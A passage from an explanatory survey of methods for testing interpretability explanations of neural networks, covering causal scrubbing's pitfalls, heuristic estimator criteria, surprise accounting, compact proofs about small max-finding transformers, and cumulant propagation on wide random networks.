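This kind of cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes. If the loss is zero on every input, scrubbing can't reduce it on some inputs to offset increases on others. Cancellation also depends on the loss function. With squared error, the network's loss in this example is 4 and the scrubbed loss is 6, so the test would have detected the missing number.

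### Comparing outputs input by input

One remedy is to check each input separately. Several readers suggested this, and Redwood researchers told Scheurer and colleagues they had started looking at the loss on individual inputs. In the example with the last number, the error changes by 2 in half the runs, which the average had hidden. The same comparison shows that the hypothesis about the hash game is false.

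*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies a similar idea to causal abstraction. As well as reporting IIA, it looks for groups of inputs within which every swap gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For the network that returns the first of two bits, and the hypothesis that it returns the second, the method would pick out 00 and 11. This shows where the hypothesis works, but the hypothesis is still false as a description of the mechanism, because it works there only when the two bits are equal.

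Matching every output doesn't rule out missing parts either. One of Redwood's researchers gave the example of a network with three components that computes

sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x).

Suppose a hypothesis names only one of the positive components. Under the usual sampling rule, the two unnamed components share a random input x′ and contribute sin(x′) − sin(x′) = 0. The output is therefore correct for every x, even though the hypothesis misses two of the three components. Interchange interventions on the named component also produce exactly the outputs the hypothesis predicts.

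Comparing individual outputs can also lead us to reject a good explanation. In the network with two features, resampling the interference preserves the mean squared error of 4. But the original and scrubbed outputs differ by 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁′x₂′, which has a mean square of 8. To make the outputs match, we would have to explain each piece of interference as well as why the network tolerates it.

Redwood's researchers and their critics disagreed about whether this is a fault. One researcher wanted to know why a network performs well on average, to predict whether it will also do well on new data, and didn't see how explaining random interference would help. A critic replied that what looks like noise on one dataset might matter on another. For example, a circuit left over from memorising the training data might do no harm on familiar inputs but cause wrong answers on new ones. We can't settle this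 with either measure, because the original data alone don't show which variation will matter later.

Another option is to change the behaviour we want to explain. A reader imagined a network that computes sin(x) on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that output cos(x) would have the same mean squared error over a full cycle. Redwood replied that if we want to explain why the network computes sin(x), we should measure the distance between the scrubbed network's output and sin(x). The reader pointed out that this requires us to know what the network computes, which we often don't.

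### Letting an adversary add details

Redwood Research's main proposal is to let an adversary add to a hypothesis. The adversary can use the operation for joining hypotheses to require that swaps preserve more relations, and tries to change the score as much as possible. If a small addition changes the score a lot, the hypothesis has left out something important. The table applies this test to the examples above.

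| Example | What the adversary adds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash game, average score | Whether the game is easy or hard | 2.625 | 0.25 |
| Interference in two halves, squared error | The value of x₁x₂ for both halves | 2 | 4 |
| Name task, lead of the right name | The name that the inhibitory heads act on | 3 | 2 |
| Two bits, absolute error | The first bit, but only when the second is 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
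| List ending in 1 or −1, absolute error | Any feature for the last number | 2 | 2 |

One of the researchers behind *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* expected an adversary to catch the paper's main examples. It catches the two-bit example but not the last-number example. Each replacement, taken alone, is an ordinary sample from the dataset, so changes from 1 to −1 are exactly as common as changes from −1 to 1. The errors of 0 and 4 therefore always balance, whatever feature the adversary adds.

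A commenter suggested a stricter version in which the adversary picks the worst replacement that the hypothesis allows. If we replace every last number with 1, the average error rises to 3 and the hypothesis fails. But this version can reject true explanations. In the network with two features, the adversary would always pick the largest interference in the dataset, and the loss would rise sharply even though the interference really is noise. Scheurer and colleagues also worried that the worst case is less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

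Letting an adversary add to a hypothesis doesn't expose an empty one, such as a hypothesis in which every node already carries the whole input, because the adversary has nothing to add. An invented circuit also survives, since restricting swaps at a location the network doesn't use leaves the output unchanged. The method also has to combine hypotheses that may rewrite the network differently, which is an unsolved problem.

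### Can any check reject every false explanation?

Redwood Research suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation. It had hoped that causal scrubbing would work like a proof checker, but now thinks this is probably *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

A simple case supports this. Take a network of logic gates and the hypothesis that one of its nodes is always 0. The hypothesis is false if even one input sets the node to 1. Deciding whether such an input exists is the *Boolean satisfiability problem*, the standard example of a hard problem in this class. A fast test that accepted every true hypothesis of this kind and rejected every false one would solve it.

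The argument applies only to hypotheses about all possible inputs. For a dataset of 1,000 inputs, we can run the network on each one and look at the node. The argument also assumes that the test must accept every true hypothesis. A test that required a proof could be fast and never accept a false hypothesis, but it would reject any hypothesis that nobody could prove, even a true one.

Computational difficulty also doesn't explain most of the failures above. Comparing a few outputs is enough to refute the hypothesis about the hash game, and swapping two nodes instead of one shows that the account of the five votes is false. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers regretted having presented scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He now preferred to describe it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can compare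 with what the network does. A wrong prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can still lead to a correct prediction.

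## Which poor arguments pass the estimator criteria?

A heuristic estimator can give a bad estimate even when every argument it receives is valid. It can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs and still change its estimate in response to an irrelevant fact, or fail to distinguish an insight from a long calculation.

### Facts that should change nothing

Neyman's estimator for Boolean circuits satisfies both requirements. It solves the linear constraints that its arguments prove, but these usually have many solutions, and the algorithm uses whichever one its solver happens to find. Neyman therefore considers the estimates arbitrary and looks at a more principled choice, the centroid, which is the average of all the solutions.

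Suppose we know only that p(C₁), p(C₂) and p(C₃), the shares of inputs on which three circuits output 1, each lie between 0 and 1. The centroid puts each share at 1/2. Let C be the circuit that outputs 1 exactly when all three do. For any three circuits, p(C) is at most the smallest of their shares and at least p(C₁) + p(C₂) + p(C₃) − 2. Adding proofs of these bounds raises the estimate of p(C₁) from 1/2 to 14/25.

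We have learned nothing about C₁, because the same facts hold for any three circuits. The estimate rises because the centroid gives equal weight to every allowed combination of the four shares. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ all have a share of 0.1, p(C) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. If they all have a share of 0.9, it can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. That range is twice as wide, so high shares get more weight. By symmetry, proofs about a circuit that outputs 1 when *any* of the three does would lower the estimate to 11/25. Someone could therefore push the estimate toward the answer they wanted by choosing which irrelevant facts to supply.

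We might at least require estimates of these shares to lie between 0 and 1. Neyman's estimator violated this requirement for the circuit x₁ AND x₂: given three correct proofs, it estimated −1/4 for the input (0, 0). If no estimate can be negative, the proofs that the output averages 0 when x₁ = 0 and when x₂ = 0 force the estimate to be 0 on every input except (1, 1). The proof that the overall average is 1/4 then forces the estimate to be 1 on (1, 1), so the estimator must get the whole truth table right.

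The same thing happens with large formulas. For Neyman's formulas with k clauses, one short proof gives the average output, (7/8)ᵏ, and 8k others show that a formula is false whenever one of its clauses fails. Given these proofs, an estimator that keeps every estimate between 0 and 1 must give the correct output for every formula on every input. By linearity, it must also give the exact share of inputs that satisfy any chosen formula. Neyman concludes that no polynomial-time estimator can keep its estimates between 0 and 1 while also satisfying linearity and respect for proofs unless P = PP, which would mean that counting problems like this one have fast solutions.

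### Valid arguments, badly chosen

Selectively chosen arguments can mislead any estimator that doesn't account for how they were chosen. In the example of the twenty digits, which sum to 78, nine are above the default guess of 4.5 and eleven are below it.

| Proofs supplied | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| Only the nine high digits | 60 + 11 × 4.5 | 109.5 |
| Only the eleven low digits | 18 + 9 × 4.5 | 58.5 |
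| All twenty | 60 + 18 | 78 |

Every proof here is correct, and the estimator responds to each one as it should. Christiano and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. If a sum has 1,000 terms equal to 1 and 1,000 equal to −1, and the default guess for each is 0, the argument moves the estimate from 0, which is correct, to 1,000.

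The criteria leave open what the estimator should do. It could return 1,000, in which case we need a separate way to identify the argument as poor. Or it could be required to detect the selection, but then its estimate would have to depend on how someone chose the arguments as well as on what they prove.

A complete calculation, like the one in the last row of the table, has the opposite fault. It gives the exact sum but no reason why the sum is 78 rather than 90. Similarly, a list of a network's outputs on all 1,000 inputs in a dataset proves what their average is without explaining it. An estimator that respects proofs must accept the list, much as causal scrubbing accepts a hypothesis in which every node carries the whole input.

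### Paying for an explanation in bits

Jacob Hilton proposed a way to compare explanations in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It builds on a pattern in proofs about a small transformer's accuracy: for a given bound, the shorter proofs made more use of the network's structure. *Surprise accounting* replaces proof length and tightness of the bound with two quantities in the same unit, bits:

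total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks in light of it.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight input bits. The bits feed two halves, each with seven AND and OR gates, and a final OR gate joins the halves. Some of the wires also have NOT gates. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

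| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per output. Specifying that the final gate is OR adds one bit to the explanation, because the gate could have been AND.

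The next explanation compares 15 wires in the top half with their counterparts in the bottom half. For the eight wires that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate. For the other seven, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The gate should therefore output TRUE 78.125% of the time. This explanation saves 15.08 bits but adds 15, so it is hardly worth having by itself.

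The benefit comes with the last observation, that wherever one half of the circuit has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Specifying this takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. Together with the earlier observations, it shows that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, so one of the two is true for any input.

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, making a negated copy and joining the two with an OR gate. The copying fixed 22 choices (15 wires and seven gates) and the final gate fixed one more, which matches the total surprise of 23 bits. When the total surprise equals the amount of selection that produced a behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

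Exhaustive calculations gain nothing under this method. Each circuit output listed adds one bit to the explanation and removes one bit of remaining surprise, so a list of 100 outputs has a total of 100 + 156 = 256, the same as no explanation. A lookup table can still be good enough if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

Cherry-picked arguments are harder to deal with. Christiano and colleagues point out that surprise accounting wouldn't stop such arguments from skewing an estimator's output, and could only help people find better arguments to give it.

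The counts also depend on a *reference class*, the set of circuits we imagine the actual one came from. Hilton counts one bit for the OR gate because the only alternative considered is AND. If each gate were equally likely to be any of four kinds, the full explanation would take 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits. If we compare the circuit only with others whose bottom half negates the top, the explanation takes one bit, for the final gate.

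The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and the lack of a principled way to make it is an obstacle to formalising the method. Surprise accounting has to explain the circuit we actually have, so we can't just look for the shortest description of the outputs, which would be a circuit that ignores its inputs and always returns TRUE.

### Errors that nobody could predict

Surprise accounting scores arguments without changing the estimator. Christiano and colleagues looked for a further condition on the estimator, starting from the principle that it shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If you expect new evidence to raise your estimate, you should raise it now. The centroid method seems to violate this principle, because we can tell in advance that proofs about an AND of three circuits will raise the estimates for all three.

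Their first formal version is *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Let Y be the sum of the twenty digits, let Π′ contain the proof for √101, and let Π contain both that proof and the one for √102. The inner estimate is 90. The outer estimate can't use the proof for √102, so the best prediction of the inner estimate is the current estimate of Y, 90.5.

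*Error orthogonality* requires that estimates of other quantities give no clue to the error either. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

If the left side weren't zero, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X. The left side can be nonzero if Π doesn't contain Π₁. For example, let X be the digit for √101, and suppose that Π₁ contains its proof but Π and Π₂ are empty. A high value of X then makes it likely that 90 is too low an estimate of Y, and the left side is the subjective covariance of X and Y, which is 8.25.

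An estimator could probably satisfy both conditions by special-casing. When estimating an expression of the form G(Y | Π) from a smaller set Π′, it could return G(Y | Π′), and when estimating the product in error orthogonality, it could return 0. Its other estimates could be as bad as before. Christiano and colleagues want the conditions to follow from the estimator's general behaviour, but they don't know how to require that. They also don't know whether special-casing would still work for an estimator that had to be linear and respect proofs.

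Even without the trick, the conditions do little to help us design an estimator. Any equation we derive from them contains the estimator's own code, so they don't determine its answer to a simple question. Neyman's related condition, that an estimator should treat its own earlier estimates as known constants, has the same problem.

### Accuracy over a population

To avoid estimates of estimates, Christiano and colleagues replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over a distribution of problems. An estimate f(Y) is *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if

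E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0.

This means adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce its mean squared error. If X is the constant 1, the estimate is right on average. If X is f(Y) itself, the estimate is *self-accurate*, and rescaling can't improve it.

For example, suppose that each problem is to find Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average and self-accurate. It isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate corrects this error.

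If we instead draw c₁ from a distribution with mean 1, the same estimate is too low by 2 on average. The average error therefore depends on the population of problems, but a particular network, or a particular sum of twenty digits, doesn't determine which population to use. Christiano and colleagues call this arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation of this approach, since they want a best guess that depends only on the arguments supplied.

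### Merging partial sums

Accuracy also turned out to be hard to achieve when combining arguments. Linear regression always gives an accurate merge of several estimates, provided we know how strongly the estimates are correlated with one another. Christiano and colleagues tested this on the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0. For four variables, the average is

Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

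In general, there is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables give 654,729,075 terms, so an argument computes only some of them. To define accuracy, the researchers drew each covariance independently from a standard Gaussian.

If P, Q and R are the three terms above, and one argument computes P + Q while another computes Q + R, adding the two would count Q twice. Regression gives each argument a weight of 2/3, so the merged estimate is (2/3)P + (4/3)Q + (2/3)R. Its error, (P − Q + R)/3, is uncorrelated with both arguments. If the arguments had no term in common, both weights would be 1, so we need to know the size of the overlap to find the right weights.

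With more variables, measuring the overlap can be extremely hard, because a short argument can cover a huge number of terms. If we divide 40 variables into ten groups of four, compute the three-term sum for each group and multiply the results, we cover 59,049 terms of the full sum.

Christiano and colleagues prove that computing the overlap between two such arguments is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They build two arguments from a logical formula. Each term in the first corresponds to a way of giving each variable the same value throughout the formula. Each term in the second corresponds to a way of satisfying every clause separately, even if a variable has different values in different clauses. The terms that appear in both arguments correspond exactly to the formula's solutions, so anyone who could compute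 the overlap could count the solutions.

This result rules out a fast general method for finding the accurate linear merge, unless such counting problems are easy. A fast but more complicated merge might still exist, though the researchers conjecture that none does. They also give an approximate method, which draws random terms from one argument and checks how many belong to the other. It can become exponentially slow when the arguments are nearly identical. A modified regression would probably avoid this slowdown, but they expect it to lose self-accuracy.

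### Three estimates of a permanent

In the other case study, accurate merging is easy but gives absurd answers. The *permanent* of a square matrix is the sum of all the products we can form by taking one entry from each row and each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Computing it for a large matrix is also #P-hard, but presumptions of independence give three quick estimates for an n × n matrix:

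- The row estimate R is n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums.
- The column estimate C is n!/nⁿ times the product of the column sums.
- The matrix estimate M is n!/n²ⁿ times the nth power of the sum of all entries.

If the entries are independent standard Gaussians, regression gives a merge that is accurate with respect to all three. For 2 × 2 matrices, it simplifies to R + C − M + 1/2. Christiano and colleagues point out that this kind of merge can be negative for matrices with no negative entries, even though the permanents of such matrices can't be negative. The table gives two examples in which every entry is positive.

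| Rows of the matrix | R | C | M | Accurate merge | RC/M | True permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (49, 7) and (7, 1) | 224 | 224 | 512 | −63.5 | 98 | 98 |
| (12, 1) and (1, 1) | 13 | 13 | 28.125 | −1.625 | 6.01 | 13 |

The sixth column shows the merge they consider natural for matrices without negative entries. The matrix estimate ignores the rule that the entries in a product must come from different rows and columns. Multiplying it by R/M corrects for the rows, and multiplying by C/M corrects for the columns, which gives RC/M. This estimate can't be negative, and it is exact for the first matrix because every entry there is a row factor times a column factor.

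But RC/M isn't accurate. Its average over the fifteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s with at least one 1 is 0.44, while the average permanent is 0.53. RC/M is also undefined for matrices whose entries sum to zero.

We could repair the accurate merge by returning one fixed nonnegative number for every matrix without negative entries and using regression for the rest. With suitable constants, this might satisfy all the conditions, but it would ignore R, C and M in the cases where we need them. Accuracy is a condition on sums of errors, so it fits poorly with estimates that we correct by multiplying. Christiano and colleagues rejected it as a substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and had no other condition that satisfied them.

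### Competing with random sampling

The 2024 paper ends with a suggestion for a different approach, in which an explanation is a statistical model of a network's activations. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that estimates from a network's structure can be at least as good as those from random sampling.

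If we average a network's output over N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well on any network of that type, in roughly the time N runs would take, when given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters. The estimator must also be *mechanistic* (roughly what Christiano and colleagues called deductive), meaning that it can't assume untested inputs resemble tested ones.

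As first stated, the principle had the same weakness as respect for proofs, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the explanation can't depend on c. If c is 100 bits long, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, far too many for a short explanation to list the answer for each.

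Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits uses only the first ten, and by chance outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should identify those ten bits but leave out the 49%, because that figure has no structural cause and the estimator can find it by running the circuit 1,024 times.

Requiring an estimator to be mechanistic limits how much selected evidence can distort its estimate. Suppose an estimator starts with an argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument connecting those inputs to the others. Even if someone had picked the 100 inputs to mislead the estimator, they would have barely moved its estimate from 0.

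The principle requires a good explanation to exist, but doesn't limit the error that a false one can cause. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanations it receives, because training might have searched through many networks and kept one with an extraordinarily high average. An explanation could include this fact, but not a short proof of it. To verify explanations, the estimator would need more time, by a factor of the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. ARC hopes instead to build explanations during training, with an algorithm that takes about as long as the training itself.

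The principle also depends on a distribution again, since it averages the error over random contexts. The choice is less arbitrary than before, because the distribution is part of the question we want to answer. The new standard requires only a small average error, which doesn't have to be uncorrelated with any list of predictors. ARC reports an algorithm that meets this standard for the permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, and Wu and colleagues have since proved a version for wide random networks.

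For networks with learned structure, the principle is still largely a plan. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its best guess is that explanations should describe structure through a form of compression related to *sophistication*. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks typical. In Hilton's example, the set might be all circuits whose bottom half negates the top.

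Such a set would serve as a reference class, and program length would give a reason to prefer one class to another. But Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

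## How far does each approach get on actual networks?

Most of the examples so far had only a few nodes, so that we could work out every swap and estimate by hand. Larger networks raise two practical problems: how long a test takes and what happens to the parts of the network the explanation leaves out.

### The cost of swapping

Causal scrubbing can be slow because the number of paths it follows can grow exponentially. A hypothesis that included all 12 attention heads in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and connected each head to every head in the next layer, would have 12¹² paths, or about 9 trillion. Real hypotheses include far fewer components. Researchers could follow a random sample of the paths, but it isn't clear that the test would be as strict.

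Scrubbing also needs other inputs that share the features the hypothesis names. If a node depends on 30 independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, only about one input in a billion matches a given input on all 30. In a dataset of a million inputs, almost every input can then be replaced only by itself. A very detailed hypothesis can therefore be slow to test and hard to refute.

An interchange intervention with one source input takes only two runs of the network and two of the high-level model, but the number of possible interventions is huge. If there are N inputs, and each of m variables can keep its value or take one from any input, there are N(N + 1)ᵐ combinations. For the network that adds three digits, this is about a billion with two variables and would be about 10³³ with ten.

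Researchers therefore test a random sample of swaps. With 10,000 swaps, the measured accuracy is usually within one percentage point of the true figure. But if the network and the high-level model disagree on one swap in a million, a sample of this size has a 99% chance of including no disagreements.

Small errors can also compound, as in the earlier example of a double pendulum simulated with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit number is accurate to about one part in 2²⁴ (roughly 17 million), so if the motion doubles any discrepancy at each step, the two simulations will no longer resemble each other after about 24 steps.

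### Proofs about small transformers

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for transformers that find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each model has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters.

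The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this type, the number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions, which they call proof strategies, and measured the length of a proof by how many arithmetic operations its program performs. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

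| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also group together all numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the attention scores to their main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² |
| As above, with a cheaper check of the attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

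The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first. It works because attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right when all the smaller numbers in a list, apart from the last, are replaced by each of their values in turn, it is also right on the original list, which mixes those values.

The shorter proofs save work by bounding parts of the model separately, but this can loosen the guarantee by ignoring relations between the parts. For example, suppose one part contributes k and another contributes −k, where k can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so we can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this loosening by moving the average effect of a shared quantity from one part to the other before bounding them. Without this step, the guarantee in the third row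 would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The results give some support to using proofs as a test of explanations. Several proofs assume that the attention scores follow one main pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. These proofs gave better guarantees for models that fit this pattern more closely. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the model fit the pattern explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee. But across all strategies, proofs that use more understanding tend to give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of the model usually leaves more out.

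A false explanation can't raise the guarantee above the true accuracy, because the mathematical argument covers every model of the same type. If we are wrong about how a model works, we get a weak bound. But in causal scrubbing, a false hypothesis can raise the score, as in the hash game. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found it. It uses the bound to measure the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity.

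The method also worked on longer lists. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The proof in the second row of the table took less than two minutes and guaranteed accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Deeper networks are likely to be harder to prove bounds for. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. If we simplify the product, the part we leave out is small. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less compute, but it leaves several small errors, and because we don't know how they combine, we have to assume the worst case. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2024), the leftover error changes the gap between two attention scores by at most about 1.8. A bound that treats part of the product as a unit gives 5.7, and one that treats each matrix separately gives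 97, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

Gross and colleagues expect this to be a problem in practice, because there may be no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case.

### An estimate for the same task

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, made an estimate of this kind for a transformer with the same design that finds the largest of ten numbers. Instead of accuracy, Wu estimated the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, on lists with no repeated numbers. The calculation assumes that the largest number is some value v and then proceeds as follows:

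1. For each possible last number, work out the attention scores for the largest number and for the others. This step needs no presumption of independence.
2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, treating the scores of different numbers as independent.
3. Add up the contributions to each possible answer. Treat the contributions as independent of one another, and treat how much attention a number gets as independent of what the head copies from it.
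4. Calculate the probability of the answer v.

Wu repeats this for every v and takes a weighted average to get the estimate. To keep the calculation short, Wu stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. Combining two independent quantities gives 100 pairs of values, which the program sorts and groups back into ten.

The second presumption in step 3 is false, since the attention a number gets and what the head copies from it both depend on which number it is. The estimate was still very close, at 0.99992 against a true value of 0.99990, and the calculation took about three seconds. The best short proof by Gross and colleagues guaranteed 91.4% accuracy for their ten-number models, whose average accuracy was 99.88%. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models, inputs and scores differ, but the proof's guarantee was thousands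 of times further from the true value than the estimate was.

A model that is almost always right is an easy case, though. Wu also made 100 less accurate versions of the model by adding random noise to all of its weights. The estimate was too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average for these versions. Testing on a random sample of 400 inputs would typically give an estimate at least as close. Unlike a proven lower bound, an estimate can also be too high without any warning.

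Wu's program doesn't test the formal requirements for an estimator either. It combines the estimator and the argument in one calculation, so we can't change the argument alone and see how the answer changes. Wu also strongly suspected that the calculation relied on too many unexplained coincidences to count as a full explanation under surprise accounting.

### Three ways to treat an unexplained error

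Proofs, causal scrubbing and heuristic estimators differ in how they treat the parts of a network that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof uses the worst case for those parts, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. Causal scrubbing replaces their values with values from another input. A heuristic estimator treats them as unrelated to one another and to everything else.

Suppose a network is right whenever the correct answer leads the alternatives. The mechanism we understand gives the correct answer a lead of 21 points on every input. A hundred components that we don't understand each add one point to that lead half the time and subtract one point the other half. The table shows the accuracy we would get from each approach if we knew nothing about how these components are related.

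| How the 100 errors are related | True accuracy | Proof | Scrubbing | Presuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 98.2% | 0% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Always all the same sign | 50% | 0% | 50% | 98.2% |
| Always cancel in pairs | 100% | 0% | 100% | 98.2% |

The proof guarantees nothing in any of these cases, because all 100 errors could be negative and together outweigh the lead. Scrubbing is right every time, because it takes all the errors from one random input, which preserves the relations between them. (If the hypothesis gave each component its own node with a constant meaning, scrubbing would draw the errors separately and return 98.2% in every row.) But scrubbing gets these figures by running the network, so it doesn't show why the errors are harmless in the third case.

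Scrubbing gives the wrong accuracy when the errors are related to the part we understand. Suppose the errors all have the same sign, and the lead is 150 when they are negative and 50 when they are positive. The network is always right. Scrubbing sometimes combines a lead of 50 with errors totalling −100, so the scrubbed network's accuracy falls to 75%. A proof that uses how often each lead occurs can guarantee 50%, since no errors can overturn a lead of 150. The presumption of independence gives almost exactly 100%, but it is close to the true accuracy only by luck.

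We can correct the estimator by pointing out a relation between the errors. An argument that they cancel in pairs raises its estimate from 98.2% to 100%, and an argument that they all have the same sign lowers it to 50%. A proof can also use the fact that the errors cancel. The first row is the hard case for proofs because the errors have no pattern to point out, so a proof has to rule out every harmful arrangement.

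The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees this as the basic problem with proofs about large networks. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with the digits of π. If nothing is special about them, a tenth should be zeros, but nobody knows how to prove that. ARC prefers to presume there is no structure and search thoroughly for exceptions, so how far we can trust the result depends on how good the search was.

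### Wide random networks

The presumption of independence is best supported in networks with random weights, where there is no learned structure to miss. Wilson Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation, which tracks statistics of the activations from layer to layer, can beat random sampling on such networks.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get a mean squared error of about ε². If each layer has n neurons, a run takes about n² operations, so sampling takes about n²/ε² operations in total. The basic version of cumulant propagation takes the same time, up to a constant factor. The factorised version takes about n/ε², so its speed advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width.

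The theorems have several conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, and so are the inputs.
- The activation functions are polynomials. This excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to it.
- For the faster version, ε² is at most about 1/n², which is the precision of sampling with n² runs.
- The guarantee is for the average error over random choices of weights, so the estimate could be bad for some individual networks.

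Their experiments used ReLU networks anyway, with up to 256 neurons per layer. They found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. For networks with four hidden layers and width 256, cumulant propagation beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and at some budgets its mean squared error was more than 100 times lower. The advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version of cumulant propagation did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, and that a wider network would therefore restore the advantage.

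These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, steps that account for few of those operations take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues think better engineering would fix this.

The results on rare events are closer to what ARC wants estimators for. Wu and colleagues changed the final activation to output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. They gave sampling and cumulant propagation about the same amount of compute, enough for 5,695 runs of the network.

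When N samples are used to estimate a small probability p, the typical error is about √(p/N), or 1/√(pN) relative to p. This exceeds 100% once p is below 1/N, so guessing zero would be more accurate. For events 100 times rarer than 1/N, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, while cumulant propagation had an error of less than 30%. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the other methods tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/N, a probability of about one in 50 million. The failure probability that Christiano and colleagues used to motivate the programme is far smaller, at 2⁻²⁵⁶.

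Wu and colleagues also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using these estimates of the loss instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network stops being random as it learns and the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

### Trained networks

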